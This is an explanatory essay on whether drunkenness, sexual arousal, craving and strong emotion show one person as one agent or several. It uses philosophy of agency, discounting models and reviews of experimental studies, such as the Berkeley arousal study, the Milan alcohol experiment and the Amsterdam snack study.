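# One person, changing states: do intoxication and strong emotion show several agents or one?

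## What would it mean for one person to be several agents?

When people are drunk, hungry, angry, sexually aroused or craving a drug, they often want things they would not want otherwise, and many later regret what they did. Psychologists have measured these shifts, economists have modelled them, and philosophers have asked what they imply about responsibility and the self. They often describe the person either as a single agent whose preferences depend on her condition, or as several agents who share a body and take turns controlling it or fight over it. Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, points out that the idea of a person as a community of agents goes back to the beginnings of behavioural economics in the 1950s.

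A woman meets friends at a bar. At six o'clock she is sober and wants two drinks and a taxi home. At midnight she is drunk and wants five more drinks and her car keys. The next morning she is horrified and thinks her six o'clock plan was right. Either one agent changed her mind twice, or something happened that was more like one agent handing control to another.

### One function or two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent broadly, as a being with the capacity to act. For this problem, a narrower definition is more useful, on which an agent is a system whose behaviour makes good sense when we attribute to it beliefs, preferences, and choices based on them. A preference is a ranking of two options. Economists usually require that an agent can rank any two options she faces, and that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. A utility function u then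 gives each option a number, so that u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when she likes x at least as much as y. A state is a passing mental or bodily condition, such as drunkenness. A self is the person as she chooses in one state, whether or not she is then a separate agent.

With made-up numbers, the two descriptions of the woman look like this.

| | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
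| Utility | u(x, s), where s is her state | u_sober(x) and u_drunk(x) |
| Taxi home at midnight | 10 if s = sober, 3 if s = drunk | 10 for the sober agent, 3 for the drunk one |
| Five more drinks, then the car | 0 if s = sober, 8 if s = drunk | 0 for the sober agent, 8 for the drunk one |
| What settles the choice | The value of s | A rule: the agent whose state prevails decides |

The two descriptions use the same numbers in different notation, so they predict the same choices. With enough freedom in defining the states or the rule, either can fit any pattern of choices. The two-agent description adds something only when its rule is richer than taking turns, for instance if both selves influence her choice at the same time, or if one hides the car keys from the other.

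State-dependence is also much more common than conflict. Someone who wants soup in January and ice cream in July has state-dependent preferences, but nobody counts her as two agents, because in January she is happy to have ice cream in July. The woman at the bar, by contrast, says at six that she should take the taxi at midnight if she is drunk by then. She is judging the midnight choice by her sober preferences, although she will make it with her drunk ones. If at six she cared only about satisfying her midnight tastes, she would leave the keys on the bar. Anyone who prefers the one-agent description therefore has to explain why she favors the taxi. Perhaps she cares about the whole night, including the chance of a crash, or perhaps she misjudges at six what she will want later, as people often do.

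Her preferences also recur. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes a person who alternates between several preferences from one whose single preference evolves with experience. If a woman slowly acquires a taste for whisky, her preference evolves, and it would be odd to say that a new agent had replaced her. But the woman at the bar alternates between the same two rankings every Friday, which is at least what one would expect if she were two agents.

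### Same person, same agent, best model

It is easy to slide between three different questions about her.

One question is about identity: whether a woman who has been drinking is the same person at midnight as she was at six. The answer bears on who owes the bar money and who gets the hangover. Hardly anyone thinks that a few drinks replace one person with another.

Whether she acts as one agent all evening is a separate question. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, whose brain implants let each of them draw on the other's thoughts and move the other's body. Some philosophers would say that only one agent remains. But Roelofs notes that Alfie and Bettie might both still exist as people, just as someone can survive massive brain damage but lose their agency. If there can be fewer agents than people, it is hard to see why there couldn't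 also be more, with two agents in one person.

A further question is which description best predicts and explains her behaviour. A bar owner could forecast his takings using two utility functions per customer without having any view about how many agents each customer is. Economists routinely build models whose agents are not individual people, and Ross gives examples in which they are households, groups of neurons, or the whole population of a country. He also observes that if one identifies the agents of general equilibrium theory (which describes how all the markets in an economy clear together) with their utility functions, then any change of function is a change of agent. On that definition the woman is trivially several agents, as is anyone who has stopped liking coffee. Ross takes this as an excellent reason not to equate such agents with people, and it is also a reason not to settle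 the present question by definition.

### When something counts as an agent

The best-known criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent, working out what desires it ought to have and what beliefs it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, that is enough for the thing to really be a believer.

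He answers the objection that even a lectern would count as an agent by arguing that the strategy must give an observer predictive power they lacked before. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and our prediction that it will stay put would always come true. But everyone already knew it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Similarly, somebody who watches the woman order a sixth drink and then says her drunk self wanted it has gained no predictive power.

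By 1981, Dennett held that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it then works is an objective fact. He was resisting the conclusion that agency depends only on the observer, although *Intentional Systems* (1971), the earlier paper in which he introduced the idea, had described a thing as an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. On the 1981 view, there could be a fact about whether treating the midnight woman as a separate agent captures a pattern that other descriptions miss.

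Researchers who study group agents define agency more explicitly, because they face the converse question of when many people make up one agent. The standard source is Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List builds on the book and requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that List and Pettit treat such conditions as jointly sufficient for agency.

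That standard is easy to meet. The woman at midnight meets it because she believes her keys are in her coat, wants to drive, and goes to the coat. The woman considered over the whole evening meets it too. Definitions of this kind can establish that an agent is present, but they don't provide a way to count agents.

Roelofs discusses a proposal by the philosopher Carol Rovane to count one agent for each rational point of view. A rational point of view is roughly a set of thoughts and intentions that comes with a commitment to making them fit together. Suppose a friend at the bar reminds the woman of her plan. If she replies that she knows what she said, but it's only two miles, she still feels she has to justify departing from the plan. If she feels no more need to do so than she would with a stranger's plan, the case for a second point of view gets stronger.

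A person could also be one agent and several at once, though. The links that make up a point of view come in degrees, so Roelofs argues that a tightly linked cluster inside a larger system can be an agent while the larger system is one too. We usually count only the largest system, but he regards this as a verbal habit. List makes a compatible point about organisations, that deep disagreement among members doesn't stop a group from being an agent as long as we need its agency to explain what it does. By the same reasoning, the woman as a whole could still be an agent even if her sober and drunk selves were in conflict.

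### Five tests

What could evidence contribute, then? At least five things about a person are open to investigation and bear on the answer.

1. Is each self consistent while the selves conflict? Group agency offers a neat picture of what to look for. Three committee members vote on p, on q, and on "p and q". One accepts all three, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q. Every member is consistent, yet the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, uses this example to explain why List and Pettit demand consistency among a group's attitudes. In the woman's case, choices that contradict each other over the evening should stop doing so once one sorts them by state. If instead she takes gin over beer, beer over water and water over gin, all at midnight, then drink has damaged an agent and has not produced a second one. Dennett compares such breakdowns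 to an amplifier that has partly melted, for which nobody can draw a sensible wiring diagram. A pass on this test is weak evidence, however, since u(x, s) also predicts consistency within each state. The test is mainly good for ruling separate agents out.

2. Does the whole set of preferences change, or only part of it? At midnight the woman may still love her sister, dislike her boss and want to wake up in her own bed. If only her rankings of drinks and transport have moved, a state variable acting on a few options looks like the natural description. Some of the movement may not even be a change in what she fundamentally wants. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish fundamental preferences from those that derive from other preferences plus information. A person who learns which of two lottery tickets has won will suddenly prefer that ticket, though her underlying wants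 are the same as before. If alcohol has merely persuaded the woman that she can drive safely, she looks like one agent with a dangerous false belief.

3. Does information fail to pass between the states? Shared evidence is one of the relations that, for Roelofs, tie thoughts into a single point of view. His most suggestive real case is that of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two hemispheres. In carefully controlled experiments such a patient may do something and have no idea why. Outside the laboratory the hemispheres coordinate through indirect cues, and the patient mostly functions as one unimpaired agent. For the woman, the relevant facts are whether she knows at midnight why she booked the taxi, and whether she remembers at breakfast what she did about it. The inference is lopsided. A real barrier would favour separate agents, although ordinary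 forgetting is a barrier of sorts too. An open channel does less to favour a single one, since separate people tell each other things all day.

4. Do the selves deal with each other strategically? Suppose the woman gives her keys to a friend at six. That could be a move against an opponent, or it could be like packing an umbrella. Moen draws the line in a useful place: in strategic interaction each party has to anticipate the other's behaviour and believe that the other is doing the same. The drunk self can't reach back to six o'clock, but she can reach forward, say by getting the friend to promise not to take the keys next Friday. Moves of that sort in both directions would be much better evidence of two agents than one hidden set of keys. Moen himself doubts that people contain anything of the kind. In his example of a real group, members of a political party who all believe that emissions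 cause warming vote to deny it, so that the party can reject a climate policy without contradicting itself, and only the members' separate aims explain the party's false belief. He then describes a woman called Linda who ignores the evidence on warming because she likes her current level of consumption, and he finds no smaller agents plotting inside her. That seems right about Linda. But she is in the same state throughout, so her case doesn't tell us much about someone who alternates.

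5. Does counting several agents explain more than adding a state variable does? List argues that if attributing agency to a group is indispensable for explaining its behaviour, this gives a provisional justification for thinking that the group really is an agent, much as physicists accept gravity because they can't explain certain phenomena without it. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street fail this requirement. For the woman, the rival to beat is cheap: one utility function plus her blood alcohol level. A second agent has to earn its place by predicting something that the rival doesn't, such as bargains or sabotage.

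The last of these matters most, and the other four largely contribute to it. It may also produce a tie. Dennett accepts that two schemes for interpreting the same individual could be about equally good and better than any others. He thinks such radical ties are negligible in practice for human beings. But he also thinks that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and want. The same could well be true of a very drunk person.

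### Drink or the clock

The woman's two choices also differ in timing, apart from any effect of alcohol. At six the later drinks are hours away, and at midnight they are in front of her. Being closer to a reward can be enough to reverse a choice. Ross lists among the central findings of behavioural economics that people reverse their preferences over time because they discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward's value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that.

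A common formula divides a reward's value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a woman values extra drinks at midnight at 50 and a clear head at eight the next morning at 100, and her k is 0.25 per hour. At six in the evening, the drinks are six hours away and worth 50/2.5 = 20, while the clear head is fourteen hours away and worth 100/4.5, or about 22, so she plans to stop early. At midnight, the drinks are worth their full 50 and the clear head is worth 100/3, or about 33, so she stays. This reversal could happen even if she had drunk nothing, because her tastes and discounting rule were the same all evening and only the delays changed. Under exponential discounting, where each hour of delay reduces value by the same proportion, she would have preferred the same option at both times.

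So a reversal between six and midnight is not yet evidence that drunkenness changed what she wants, because the nearness of the drinks could also have caused it. To test nearness alone, an experimenter could keep her sober and seat her at the bar at midnight. Or the experimenter could ask her, while drunk, to choose between the taxi and the car for next Friday. If only nearness matters, she should pick the taxi, because next Friday's drinks are still distant. If alcohol has changed her tastes, the change should tend to affect that choice too.

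## How much do preferences shift with arousal, craving, emotion and drink?

Suppose an experimenter has shown that drink, not the time, changed the woman's choice at midnight. Drink could have done so in three ways. She may believe something new, for instance that she can drive safely. She may believe what she believed at six but not be thinking about it. Or she may care less about a crash than she did at six. Only the last is a change in what she wants, and we can't tell from her choice alone which one happened.

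Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the convenience of driving home rather than taking a taxi is worth 3 to her, avoiding a crash is worth 200, and she puts the chance of a crash at 5%. When she is sober, driving is worth 3 − (0.05 × 200) = −7 to her, so she takes the taxi. If drink lowers her estimate of the chance to 1%, driving is worth 3 − (0.01 × 200) = 1. If her estimate stays the same but she gives a crash only a fifth of its usual weight because she is hardly thinking about it, driving is worth 3 − (0.2 × 0.05 × 200) = 1. If she minds a crash only a fifth as much, driving is worth 3 − (0.05 × 40) = 1, so she drives in all three cases.

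To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could ask her what she thinks her chances of crashing are, or remind her of the crash and see whether she changes her mind. Information should correct a mistaken belief and a reminder should restore attention, but neither should do much if she has stopped caring. Few experiments separate all three explanations, though several separate two. Most compare a hot state, one of strong drive or emotion, with a cold state, one without it.

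### Sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students at Berkeley to answer questions about sex on a laptop at home, either in their ordinary state or while masturbating to erotic pictures. The students answered by moving a marker along a scale from "no" (0) through "possibly" (50) to "yes" (100). In the aroused sessions, the program accepted answers only while a man rated his arousal at 75% of the maximum or higher. Eleven men did a single unaroused session. The other 24 answered in both states, at least a day apart, so the researchers could compare each man's answers in the two states.

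| Question, in shortened form | Unaroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Are women's shoes erotic? | 42 | 65 |
| Is just kissing frustrating? | 41 | 69 |
| Is a woman sexy when she's sweating? | 56 | 72 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner of unknown history? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant even if the man pulls out first? | 92 | 92 |

In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, Imhoff and Schmidt calculated that the average answer rose from about 36 to 53 across all the questions where arousal should have raised the score, a big shift, roughly from leaning towards no to "possibly".

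The last two rows of the table are the most useful for this question. Aroused men knew as well as unaroused ones that withdrawal is unreliable, and their answers about whether a friend could pass on an infection hardly differed (86 and 89). Yet they were much less inclined to use a condom. Their factual beliefs about risk therefore can't explain the shift, which leaves attention and wants. Ariely and Loewenstein describe arousal as both producing a kind of tunnel vision, in which people lose sight of other goals, and changing how people see the trade-off between a condom's benefits and drawbacks.

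The shift also seems to have worn off. Twelve of the men answered unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again, and their two sets of unaroused answers did not differ significantly. Someone alternating between two rankings, as the woman at the bar does every Friday, would show this pattern. With only twelve men, though, a small lasting change could easily have gone undetected.

The questions were hypothetical, and arousal may only have made the men more candid. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that answers to the most embarrassing questions should then have shifted most, and they didn't. Imhoff and Schmidt worry that some of the aroused men may have stopped reading carefully, because they had to switch between pictures, an arousal meter and the questions while masturbating. Random clicking would pull every average towards 50, and the aroused average did end up near there. But the individual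 items count against this explanation. The average answer about sweating moved away from 50, from 56 to 72, and the average answer about pregnancy stayed at 92, when careless clicking would have lowered it.

Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments, with women as well as men, to test whether arousal lowers people's inhibitions in general or only their sexual ones. They used some of the original sexual questions and wrote a matching set about non-sexual behaviour that people usually hold back from because of what others might think. In an online pilot study with 101 people, both sets of scores rose by similar amounts when people answered as if they didn't care about others' opinions. The non-sexual questions could therefore have detected a general loss of inhibition if there had been one.

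In the first experiment, 84 students listened either to an erotic story or to a description of someone's experiences with cats. Those who heard the erotic story gave bolder answers to the sexual questions, by 0.94 standard deviations for men and 0.51 for women, but their answers to the non-sexual questions did not reliably differ. The second experiment, with 86 students, used better-matched stories and mixed the sexual and non-sexual questions. Again, only the answers to the sexual questions shifted, by 0.48 standard deviations for men and 0.67 for women.

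These figures leave out 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second, who either heard erotic stories without becoming aroused or reported arousal after neutral ones. Excluding people because of how they reacted partly undoes random assignment, since people who are easily aroused may already be bolder about sex. With everyone included, the effect on sexual answers was still barely significant in the first experiment but not significant in the second (p = 0.11). The arousal was also mild, averaging 32 out of 100 in the first experiment, whereas the Berkeley men had to reach 75.

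*Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Wellington, New Zealand, reports another retest, with 91 men and women. It used explicit video clips and imagined romantic scenarios, with anger, amusement and neutral conditions for comparison. Arousal again shifted participants' sexual decisions, but by less than in the Berkeley experiment. Physiological measures of arousal did not match what participants reported, which is a problem for the other experiments because they rely on self-reports. Across these studies, the effect is probably real in both sexes but smaller than the first experiment suggested.

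None of this shows how arousal affects choices unrelated to sex when something is at stake. Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) tested that with 144 men in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*. Explicit pictures were shown to 91 of the men, and the other 53 saw pictures of things like office supplies and tiles. Each man made 80 decisions, with a new picture before each, and was paid according to one decision picked at random.

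When the men chose between less money now and more in a week, they took the larger sum 64% of the time after explicit pictures and 63% after neutral ones. They chose the healthier of two snacks 46% of the time after explicit pictures and 48% after neutral ones. Their arithmetic and their willingness to gamble to avoid a loss didn't change. When they could gamble for a gain, the explicit group picked the option with the higher average payoff, usually the gamble, 61% of the time, against 51% for the neutral group. The explicit group was also slightly worse at estimating how many times a letter appeared in a grid after seeing an irrelevant number. Both differences were close to the threshold for statistical significance, and with seven kinds of task, chance alone would produce at least one difference that strong about a third of the time.

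Earlier results conflict with this. Ariely and Loewenstein mention in a footnote that their aroused men gave more short-sighted and risk-seeking answers about hypothetical money, and Jahedi and colleagues cite three experiments in which sexual images made men much more impatient. The 2016 experiment deserves more weight than the footnote because it used real money and a much larger sample. But its pictures were a milder treatment than Berkeley's (the men rated their arousal at 2.7 out of 5), and the snacks arrived a week later, so it didn't test which snack an aroused man chooses when he can eat it immediately.

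### Craving

Craving is easier to study with real goods. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) recruited 35 patients from a methadone programme who had mainly used heroin, and analysed data from 29. Methadone is a long-acting opioid that doctors prescribe to hold off withdrawal and reduce craving. The researchers tested patients shortly after a daily dose and about 24 hours after a dose, in random order, and 23 of the 29 completed both sessions. Craving was higher in the 24-hour session by about a fifth of the scale.

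The patients bid on snacks and household goods, not drugs. On the first day, each patient rated 40 of these items for how desirable they were and how strongly they brought drug use to mind. The researchers then picked 12 items for each patient so that the two ratings were nearly unrelated. Otherwise, a higher bid for a drug-related item might only have meant that the patient already liked it more. In the later sessions, patients said how much they would pay, from $0 to $15, for one, three, five or eight units of each item. An auction at the end turned one randomly chosen bid into a real purchase, which gave patients a reason to bid what the items were worth to them at that moment.

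Patients generally bid less for drug-related goods, which makes sense for people trying to stay off heroin. That reluctance weakened as a patient's craving rose. Stress, boredom and unhappiness tended to rise with craving, but they didn't explain the change in bids.

Biernacki and colleagues argue that craving multiplies the value of these goods. Suppose a patient would pay $2 for one unit and $5.60 for eight. If craving added a fixed dollar to each bid, he would pay $3 and $6.60, but if it multiplied each bid by 1.5, he would pay $3 and $8.40, so the effect would grow with the amount on offer. The patients' actual bids fitted multiplication better. The researchers also fitted the curve ωq^α to the bids, where q is the quantity, ω sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly extra units lose their appeal. For drug-related goods, ω rose with craving, while α showed no detectable change.

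On this account, a craving patient still prefers more to less, and his tenth unit adds less than his first in the same proportion as before. Craving changes the rate at which he would trade drug-related goods for others. If he likes a lighter and a bag of crisps equally, and only the lighter reminds him of heroin, craving raises the amount he would pay for the lighter but not for the crisps. A single utility function can describe this: u(x, s) equals v(x) for ordinary goods and g(s) × v(x) for drug-related ones, where s is his state and g(s) rises with craving. This is about as simple as a state-dependent model can be, and it needs no second set of preferences. Some of the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in people craving a particular snack, whose extra willingness to pay halved in under an hour.

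The evidence for selectivity is less clear than this description suggests. The main regression implies that moving from no craving to maximum craving raises a patient's bid by about $0.71 for an item with no connection to drugs and by $1.92 for one with the strongest connection. After adjustment for session, those figures were $1.57 and $2.37, so bids for ordinary goods may have risen too, though by less. The amounts are also modest. The average difference in craving between sessions, a fifth of the scale, would add about 40 cents to the bid for a strongly drug-related item. The tests for multiplication were only just significant, and failing to detect a change in α among 29 people doesn't show that α stayed fixed. The patients were also in treatment and bidding for things like snacks, and offering heroin itself might well have produced a larger effect.

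### Alcohol

People who drink also expect to be drunk, and the expectation can change their behaviour. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* (Corazzini, Filippin and Vanin, 2015) separated this effect from that of the alcohol itself by using three groups of students in Milan. One group drank peach juice mixed with alcohol. Another drank peach juice with a little grappa floated on top, so that it smelled alcoholic, and knew only that the drink might contain alcohol. A third did the same tasks without hearing alcohol mentioned. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the alcohol, and comparing the last two shows the effect of thinking one may have drunk it.

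| Average | Alcohol (20 people) | Placebo (19) | No mention (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured blood alcohol, grams per litre | 0.60 | 0.02 | not measured |
| The person's own estimate | 0.72 | 0.37 | not asked |
| Extra euros wanted for waiting eight days for €20 | 13.10 | 9.74 | 9.62 |
| Gift to Médecins Sans Frontières, out of €20 | 4.65 | 7.18 | 9.50 |
| Gift to an economics website, out of €20 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 4.98 |
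| Highest price offered for an electronic game, in euros | 3.15 | 3.92 | 7.03 |
| Playing cards expected to match one's own, out of 21 | 10.55 | 10.79 | 11.71 |

People in the placebo group, who drank only flavoured juice, offered a little over half as much for the game as people who had never heard alcohol mentioned. Adding real alcohol made little further difference. Without the placebo group, the lower offers would have looked like an effect of alcohol itself.

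Alcohol itself seems to have made people more impatient. Under the discounting formula from the woman's choice between more drinks and a clear head, 1 + kD, the average amounts people demanded to wait eight days imply a k of about 0.08 per day in the alcohol group and 0.06 in the placebo group. Another possible explanation of the woman's night out, then, is that her liking for drinks and for a clear head both stay the same, but alcohol makes her discount the morning more steeply.

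Corazzini and colleagues also measured one kind of belief, optimism. Each person drew a card and guessed how many of 21 cards would share its colour, with a prize for a correct guess. Drinkers were no more optimistic than anyone else. Their overall willingness to take risks didn't change detectably either, though women may have become more cautious. Drink seemed to reduce gifts to the medical charity. So in this experiment alcohol appears to have changed how people weighed delay, and perhaps other people's needs, without making them more optimistic.

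The results are fragile, though. The effect on impatience is significant at the 5% level when the researchers use each person's measured blood alcohol, but only at the 10% level when they compare the alcohol and placebo groups. The drop in charitable gifts is also significant only at the 10% level. 0.6 grams per litre is just above the Italian driving limit. The woman at midnight, who has had several drinks and plans five more, would probably be well past that, and the researchers suspect that larger doses would have larger effects.

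Drinkers' own impressions suggest a broader change. Winograd, Steinley and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, brought 156 people into the laboratory in same-gender groups of friends and gave alcohol to half of them. The groups did activities designed to bring out different sides of their personalities, and between 5 and 17 trained raters scored each person from recordings. The measures covered the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

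Drinkers reported changes in all five personality traits, but raters robustly saw a difference between drinkers and sober participants only in extraversion. Winograd says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think* that this gap between self-reports and raters' observations surprised the researchers. Someone may feel much less anxious without looking it. Still, anyone who says "I'm a different person when I drink" is probably exaggerating, at least as far as other people can tell. Personality scores aren't preferences, but the result suggests that someone who knows a friend well when sober could still predict most of her behaviour after a few drinks by assuming she had become more outgoing.

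The psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed that alcohol works mainly on attention, a theory called alcohol myopia. As *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* explains the theory, alcohol reduces the capacity to process information, so drinkers respond disproportionately to whatever is most salient and neglect what is peripheral. Something can be salient because it stands out in the surroundings or is already active in the person's mind. For instance, most people like to think well of themselves, so flattering facts come to mind first when they judge themselves. Drunk people rely on those facts even more and rate themselves too highly.

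The theory predicts that a drunk man's response to an insult depends on what stands out to him. He may throw a punch because the insult holds his attention more than the reasons for walking away. But according to *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, a review of research on drink and violence, the theory also implies that he need not become aggressive if peaceful responses stand out after the provocation. His values could be the same in both situations. If drink had simply given him a taste for fighting, what stood out to him should matter much less.

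At midnight, her friends, the next round and the keys in her coat stand out to the woman at the bar, while the crash is only a possibility. Myopia also fits the Milan results fairly well, since money today is more vivid than money next week, and one's own €20 is more vivid than a distant patient. But a real change in how much people care about the future or about strangers would fit them too. The Milan experiment contained no reminders, so it can't separate the two explanations.

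There is some direct evidence that alcohol narrows attention. Harvey, Bayless and Hyams (2017), in *Alcohol increases inattentional blindness when cognitive resources are not consumed*, tested drinkers in a bar for inattentional blindness, which is failing to notice something conspicuous but unexpected while busy with a task. Alcohol increased this blindness when the task was easy. They had predicted from myopia theory that alcohol would do most harm when the task was hard, because a hard task leaves less attention to spare. Drinkers do seem to miss things, but a simple reduction in available attention doesn't fully explain when.

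### Anger and fear

The best evidence on how emotions affect beliefs and wants comes from work on risk. In 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that anger and fear, though both unpleasant, have opposite effects on how people judge and take risks. They reasoned that anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, so it should make people more optimistic and more willing to gamble, while fear comes with uncertainty and a lack of control, so it should make them more pessimistic and less willing to gamble.

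In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies online with 780 Americans. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Participants filled in questionnaires about how angry, fearful and happy they generally were, then did two tasks that look similar but measure different things.

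The first task measured beliefs by asking people to estimate their own chances of 23 events, such as having a heart attack within ten years or receiving an award, compared with those of others of their age and gender. In the second, they imagined a pandemic and chose between a programme with a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. The problem stated the probabilities, which left little room for a participant's own optimism to affect the choice. If fearful people still avoided the gamble, that would suggest that they disliked risk itself and didn't merely expect the worst.

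On the first task, fearful people were less optimistic, as the theory predicts, and happier people were more optimistic. Angrier people were also more optimistic, but only when the researchers held fear and happiness constant. Without that adjustment, anger was correlated with slightly lower optimism (−0.15), because angry people also tend to be fearful and unhappy. When Lu and colleagues looked at bad events alone, angrier people were more pessimistic even after the adjustment.

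On the second task, fear had no detectable connection with people's choices. Each extra point on a four-point anger scale was associated with a shift of 0.42 points toward gambling on a six-point scale. Since the theory makes predictions about both emotions, the researchers conclude that their results don't support it for risk preference. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, calls the evidence "mixed" in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which seems fair.

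If fear works mainly by changing estimates of what is likely, a frightened person who refuses a gamble may want the same things she wanted when calm. Like someone who learns which lottery ticket has won, she would be choosing differently because her beliefs had changed, though she may be wrong about the odds. Anger seems harder to explain this way, since it was linked to both tasks.

The questionnaires measured lasting dispositions, so the study compares fearful people with calmer ones and doesn't follow anyone as they become afraid and calm down again. Lerner and Keltner's fourth study did induce emotions, but Lu and colleagues left that for later work. Their results can guide a search for changes within one person, but can't establish that such changes happen.

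### Does all of her change, or part?

The second of the five tests is whether a change of state replaces the whole set of preferences or changes only some of them. In the evidence so far, arousal and craving mostly change only some. Aroused people give different answers about sex, but their choices about money and snacks hardly change. Craving most increases the value people place on drug-related goods, though it may also somewhat increase the value they place on other goods. A state variable that acts on a limited set of options can explain both patterns fairly well.

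Alcohol is harder to classify because a rise in impatience (k) affects every choice that involves a delay, from ordering another drink to replying rudely to one's boss, whereas sex is a single domain. The woman's behaviour might therefore change in many areas at once because one parameter changed. An observer could easily mistake that for a new set of values, but it is one of the simplest changes to write into a single utility function.

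A narrow change in preferences weakens one argument for a second agent, which is that being drunk or craving something broadly changes what a person cares about. It doesn't prove that there is only one agent, since two sisters can agree about nearly everything and still be two agents. Researchers haven't found such a broad change, but they haven't looked very hard. The experiments here asked about sex, money, snacks and household goods, not whether people still loved their families or wanted to keep their jobs. Most also compared different people, not the same person in two states.

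A better test would ask the same people a wide range of questions sober and drunk, at higher doses than in Milan, and would vividly remind some of them of the consequences just before they chose. If the woman hands over her keys once a friend makes her picture the crash, she probably still had her six o'clock values at midnight but wasn't attending to them. If she pictures it clearly, gives the same odds of a crash as she did at six and drives anyway, what she wants has changed. That wouldn't make her two agents, but it would be a change that a second agent might explain.

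## How well do people foresee what they will want in another state?

The woman at the bar could give a friend her keys at six o'clock, but she will only bother if she expects to want to drive at midnight. People often get such forecasts wrong. They usually know which way a change of state will push them, but they underestimate how far. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap because it resembles a failure to understand how somebody else feels. If the sober woman understands her drunk self no better than she understands a stranger, that might seem a reason to count two agents.

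### Visceral factors

The theory comes from *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996). Loewenstein, who later ran the arousal experiment with Ariely, groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug craving as visceral factors. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and each changes how much a person wants some things relative to others. Hunger, for instance, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

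Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors from tastes. A taste for barbecued chicken is stored in memory and changes slowly, through experience and reflection. Hunger, a visceral factor, comes and goes within hours, depends on things like a missed lunch, and doesn't permanently change how someone is disposed to behave. He adds that he would obviously be better off without pain, but that whether he would be better off with different preferences is an abstract philosophical question. In that respect, hunger and pain are more like things a person consumes or suffers than like values. If drunkenness worked the same way, it would happen to the woman without making her someone else. But drunkenness isn't on his list of visceral factors, and it impairs thinking as well as changing how people feel.

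The strength of a visceral factor also affects how much choice a person has. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early. Someone sleepier may have to put the alarm clock across the room to get himself out of bed. At the extreme, there may be no choice to explain, since nobody decides to fall asleep at the wheel. A second agent would have to act on beliefs and preferences, so the cases where people seem least like themselves can be the weakest evidence for one.

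Loewenstein expected these effects to be fairly specific. Hunger, for example, should make people impatient for food but have little effect on how they choose between money now and money later. Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you’re hungry* describes an experiment in which some people fasted for ten hours and others ate within two hours of the session. Both groups then chose between options such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. Hunger also changed their decisions about non-food items, so its effects seem to be broader than Loewenstein expected.

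His main claim is that people give too much weight to the visceral factors they feel now and too little to those they will feel later, have felt before, or see in others.

| Form | At the bar |
|---|---|
| Cold to hot | At six, the sober woman is sure she will be happy to take the taxi |
| Hot to cold | At midnight, she agrees to drinks at noon the next day |
| Looking back | At breakfast, she can't understand why she drove |
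| Towards other people | A sober friend thinks she could easily have stopped after two |

One of Loewenstein's examples is a 1984 study of pregnant women by Christensen-Szalanski. Most said they wanted to give birth without anaesthesia, and most changed their minds once labour began. Christensen-Szalanski attributed this to hyperbolic discounting, in which nearness in time alone can reverse a choice. Loewenstein objects that some of the women should then have changed their minds shortly before labour, as the pain approached, but none did. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so they weren't simply learning for the first time how much it hurts.

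### Choosing for a later state

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later. Each person chose either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers told each person at which of those two times the snack would arrive. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack in each of the four resulting groups of 50.

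| | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing while full | 56% | 26% |

People who were full when they chose only partly allowed for their future hunger. Among them, 56% picked an unhealthy snack for a hungry afternoon and 26% picked one for after lunch, but 78% of people who were already hungry picked one for the hungry afternoon, a gap of 22 percentage points. Hungry people made the opposite mistake when choosing for a time when they would be full, picking unhealthy snacks more often than full people did by 16 percentage points. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

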